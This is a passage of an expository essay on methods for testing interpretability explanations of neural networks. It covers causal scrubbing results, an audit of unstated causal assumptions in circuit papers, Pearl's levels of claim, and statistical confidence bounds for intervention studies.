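The shuffled loss is the loss of the intact model when the correct labels are randomly reassigned among the inputs. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the original, and 0% means it does as badly as the original on shuffled labels. Scores can fall outside this range.

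A score of zero corresponds to very poor performance, because a confident model has a high loss on shuffled labels. Suppose half the labels are "yes" and the model gives every right answer a probability of 99.97%. Its loss is 0.0003, and its shuffled loss is about 4.06. A model that always gave both answers a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so it would score 83%. The score is therefore more useful for comparing explanations of the same model than as an absolute grade.

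Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A sequence is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and no closing bracket comes before its partner. The hypothesis had three parts:

1. Three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two of them check that the numbers are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening bracket. The third checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
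2. The two counting heads use only the first position, where an earlier head has written the proportion of opening brackets.
3. The depth head uses every position and depends on whether the depth is negative there, reading from right to left.

Claims 1 and 2 together recovered 88% of the loss, and claims 1 and 3 recovered 84%. All three together recovered 72% in a test that combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. The team concluded that the account was reasonably accurate but missed some pathways or misidentified some features.

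More specific hypotheses tend to score lower because they permit more swaps. A hypothesis that treats every detail of the input as important permits no swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how specific the hypothesis was.

The team also studied induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, in a two-layer language model. They first tested a simple account in which the head finds an earlier copy of the current token and copies the token after it. This account recovered only 35% of the loss. The score rose to 86% after the team let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowed information to flow through more paths, and treated three earlier heads separately. Some increase was likely, because each new path rules out some swaps, but the low first score showed that the simple account was incomplete.

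### Wrong explanations that pass

An incomplete explanation can score well if its omissions cancel. Suppose one head adds 4 to the logit difference, a second adds 1 and a third subtracts 1, for a total of 4. Testing an explanation that mentions only the first head means randomising the other two. If their randomised contributions average zero, the average total is still 4, and the explanation appears complete. Chan and colleagues give a real example, the negative name movers of the indirect object circuit, whose omission can make an explanation look better than it is.

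Scrubbing can improve a model. If two parts make the same random error of −1 or +1, their errors add up to −2 or +2, and the average squared error is 4. Drawing the two activations from different inputs makes the errors independent, which halves the average squared error to 2. An explanation that wrongly treats the errors as unrelated would therefore score above 100%.

Errors can also cancel between examples, because the score compares average losses. If scrubbing raises the loss on one input from 0.1 to 0.9 and lowers it on another from 0.9 to 0.1, the average doesn't change. The team preferred averages because matching each output would require explaining the model's random errors as well as its successes.

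Scrubbing misses other mistakes because the data contain no suitable swap. If every input with property X also has property Y, scrubbing cannot distinguish an X detector from a Y detector. It also requires exact matches, so it cannot swap activations that represent nearly equal quantities. Chan and colleagues suggested letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis to see whether its score changes, and they regarded any explanation that passes as provisional.

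Buck Shlegeris, one of the authors, later said the project had mainly contributed negative results. The project helped persuade the team to stop working on interpretability within months. He thought others had not adopted the method partly because it is awkward to implement and makes explanations look bad. He also doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model beyond toy examples. Someone pointed out in reply that researchers had used the method with some success on small models, including one that does modular arithmetic. One of the authors also admitted being confused about how to interpret the scores.

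### From routine test to "proof"

Causal scrubbing was a response to the ad hoc methods that researchers used to test their explanations. Mueller and colleagues found in 2024 that most studies still used such methods. Interventions themselves had become routine, however. The graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) presents activation patching as a way to make "definitive causal claims" and to move from speculation to "rigorous causal proof". It also describes causal scrubbing as a step towards formally proving which algorithm a model uses, although the method's inventors explicitly contrasted it with mathematical proof.

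*From Approximation to Emergence*, published the same year, is more careful. It warns that a patch can succeed even if the patched variable is not the only cause, and can fail even if the variable is relevant. It recommends combining patching with ablation, path patching, new families of prompts and control patches to unrelated activations.

### An audit of unstated assumptions

The most direct criticism of current practice comes from Lin and Liu (2026), who argue in *Position* that a paper making a causal claim should state its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence supports that claim rather than another. For activation patching, they list three: the proposed components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant ones, and the chosen score captures the behaviour of interest. They object to papers that treat a high faithfulness score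 or a large ablation effect as proof that these conditions hold.

They examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing, including the original papers on the indirect object circuit, ACDC and Boundless DAS. One person coded each paper.

| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section that states identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
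| A test that could refute the assumptions | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used in place of assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the ten abstracts made an explicit causal claim, but neither gave a basis for it. The other eight made causal claims implicitly. Only two papers clearly separated validation from identification, and both, including one by Makelov and colleagues, were critiques of existing methods.

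Two people then coded a larger set of 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and publication details. They found no section on assumptions in any of the papers, but they couldn't tell from this material whether the main text had one. They found a validation score used in place of assumptions in 19 papers under a strict rule and 26 under a looser one. The coders agreed only weakly on how far papers disclosed their assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

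Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not claim that the sample represents the field. Some of their judgements also seem harsh. For example, they recorded no test of assumptions for the indirect object circuit, although Wang and colleagues had tested whether the circuit was complete and reported that it failed their hardest test. The audit is better evidence that papers rarely gather their assumptions in one place than that researchers ignore them.

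Lin and Liu want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section. Authors would test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if it is false, or specify what result would count against it. The proposal follows econometrics, where authors routinely state such assumptions. Interpretability researchers can measure the effect of a patch without these assumptions, but need them to claim that the patch shows how the unaltered network works. Lin and Liu acknowledge that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests.

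### Three levels of claim

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* proposes sorting claims by Pearl's three levels. An association claim might be that a probe can predict tense from a layer's activations. An intervention claim might be that replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 0.3 on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case. It might be that the model would have answered "Rome" to a specific prompt if it had taken the subject to be the Colosseum. Evidence at one level does not by itself establish a claim at a higher level.

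A researcher can test a counterfactual about a specified activation with a single patch. The Colosseum claim is harder to test because it does not specify which activations to change. The researcher must first show that a particular change makes the model represent the subject as the Colosseum, and the dispute over learned subspaces shows how uncertain that step can be.

### Statistical guarantees

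Even a modest claim about an average effect depends on how many tests the researcher ran and when they stopped. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) developed statistical tests for circuits and applied them to six published examples. The tests assessed whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts.

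Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, offers a more general method. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, then scores each test between 0 and 1. The quantity of interest is the average score over all those inputs and interventions. After *n* random tests, a standard confidence interval extends on each side of the measured average by:

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

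For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and 2,000 tests give a margin of about 0.03. This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. The simplest version widens the margin at 2,000 tests to about 0.07. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary narrowed it to about 0.005 in an experiment on the indirect object task.

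In that experiment, Asiaee restored small groups of heads in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small. A group of 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the clean behaviour on average, and the adaptive method needed 102 tests to certify a recovery of at least 90%. A group of three name movers recovered 96.4% and needed 110 tests. Both figures are statistically secure, but the three heads are clearly not the whole mechanism because, like the later unit in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, they depend on earlier heads.

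The choice of interventions can also change the conclusion. Asiaee simplified one layer of a digit classifier by keeping the 256 of its 512 units whose activations varied most. The simplified network agreed with the original on 99.0% of tests when each kept unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

Researchers who test many components and report the best one need a further correction. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads gets its own 95% interval, about seven can be expected to miss the true value. Asiaee's method can correct for this, but the paper states that it addresses only estimation, not whether an explanation has captured the right causal structure.

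### When a prediction is enough

The evidence a study needs depends on its claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues apply this principle to sparse autoencoder features. A description of a feature should predict when the feature is active on new examples, including ones chosen to mislead. A study that uses a feature for prediction needs to show that the predictions are accurate on new data and compare them with those of simpler methods. A study that uses a feature to change a model's behaviour needs to compare this with other ways of changing it and check for side effects. Only a claim about mechanism also needs evidence that the original model uses the feature, including tests of alternative pathways.

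By this standard, a probe that only predicts or monitors a property needs no causal intervention to justify it. The tense probes that Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained could have served as detectors even though the networks did not need tense for their task. A monitor should be judged by how often it misses the property or raises a false alarm, especially on inputs unlike its training data. A probe that relies on an accidental correlation may fail on such inputs, so it needs testing on them whether or not anyone understands the mechanism.

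Researchers also need observations to decide where to intervene. Bau and colleagues, for example, looked for tree and door units before switching them on and off. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats probes, attention maps and saliency maps (which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output) as clues that need causal tests. Causal scrubbing cannot supply the hypothesis it tests, and the bracket hypothesis came from the team's earlier, informal study of the same model.
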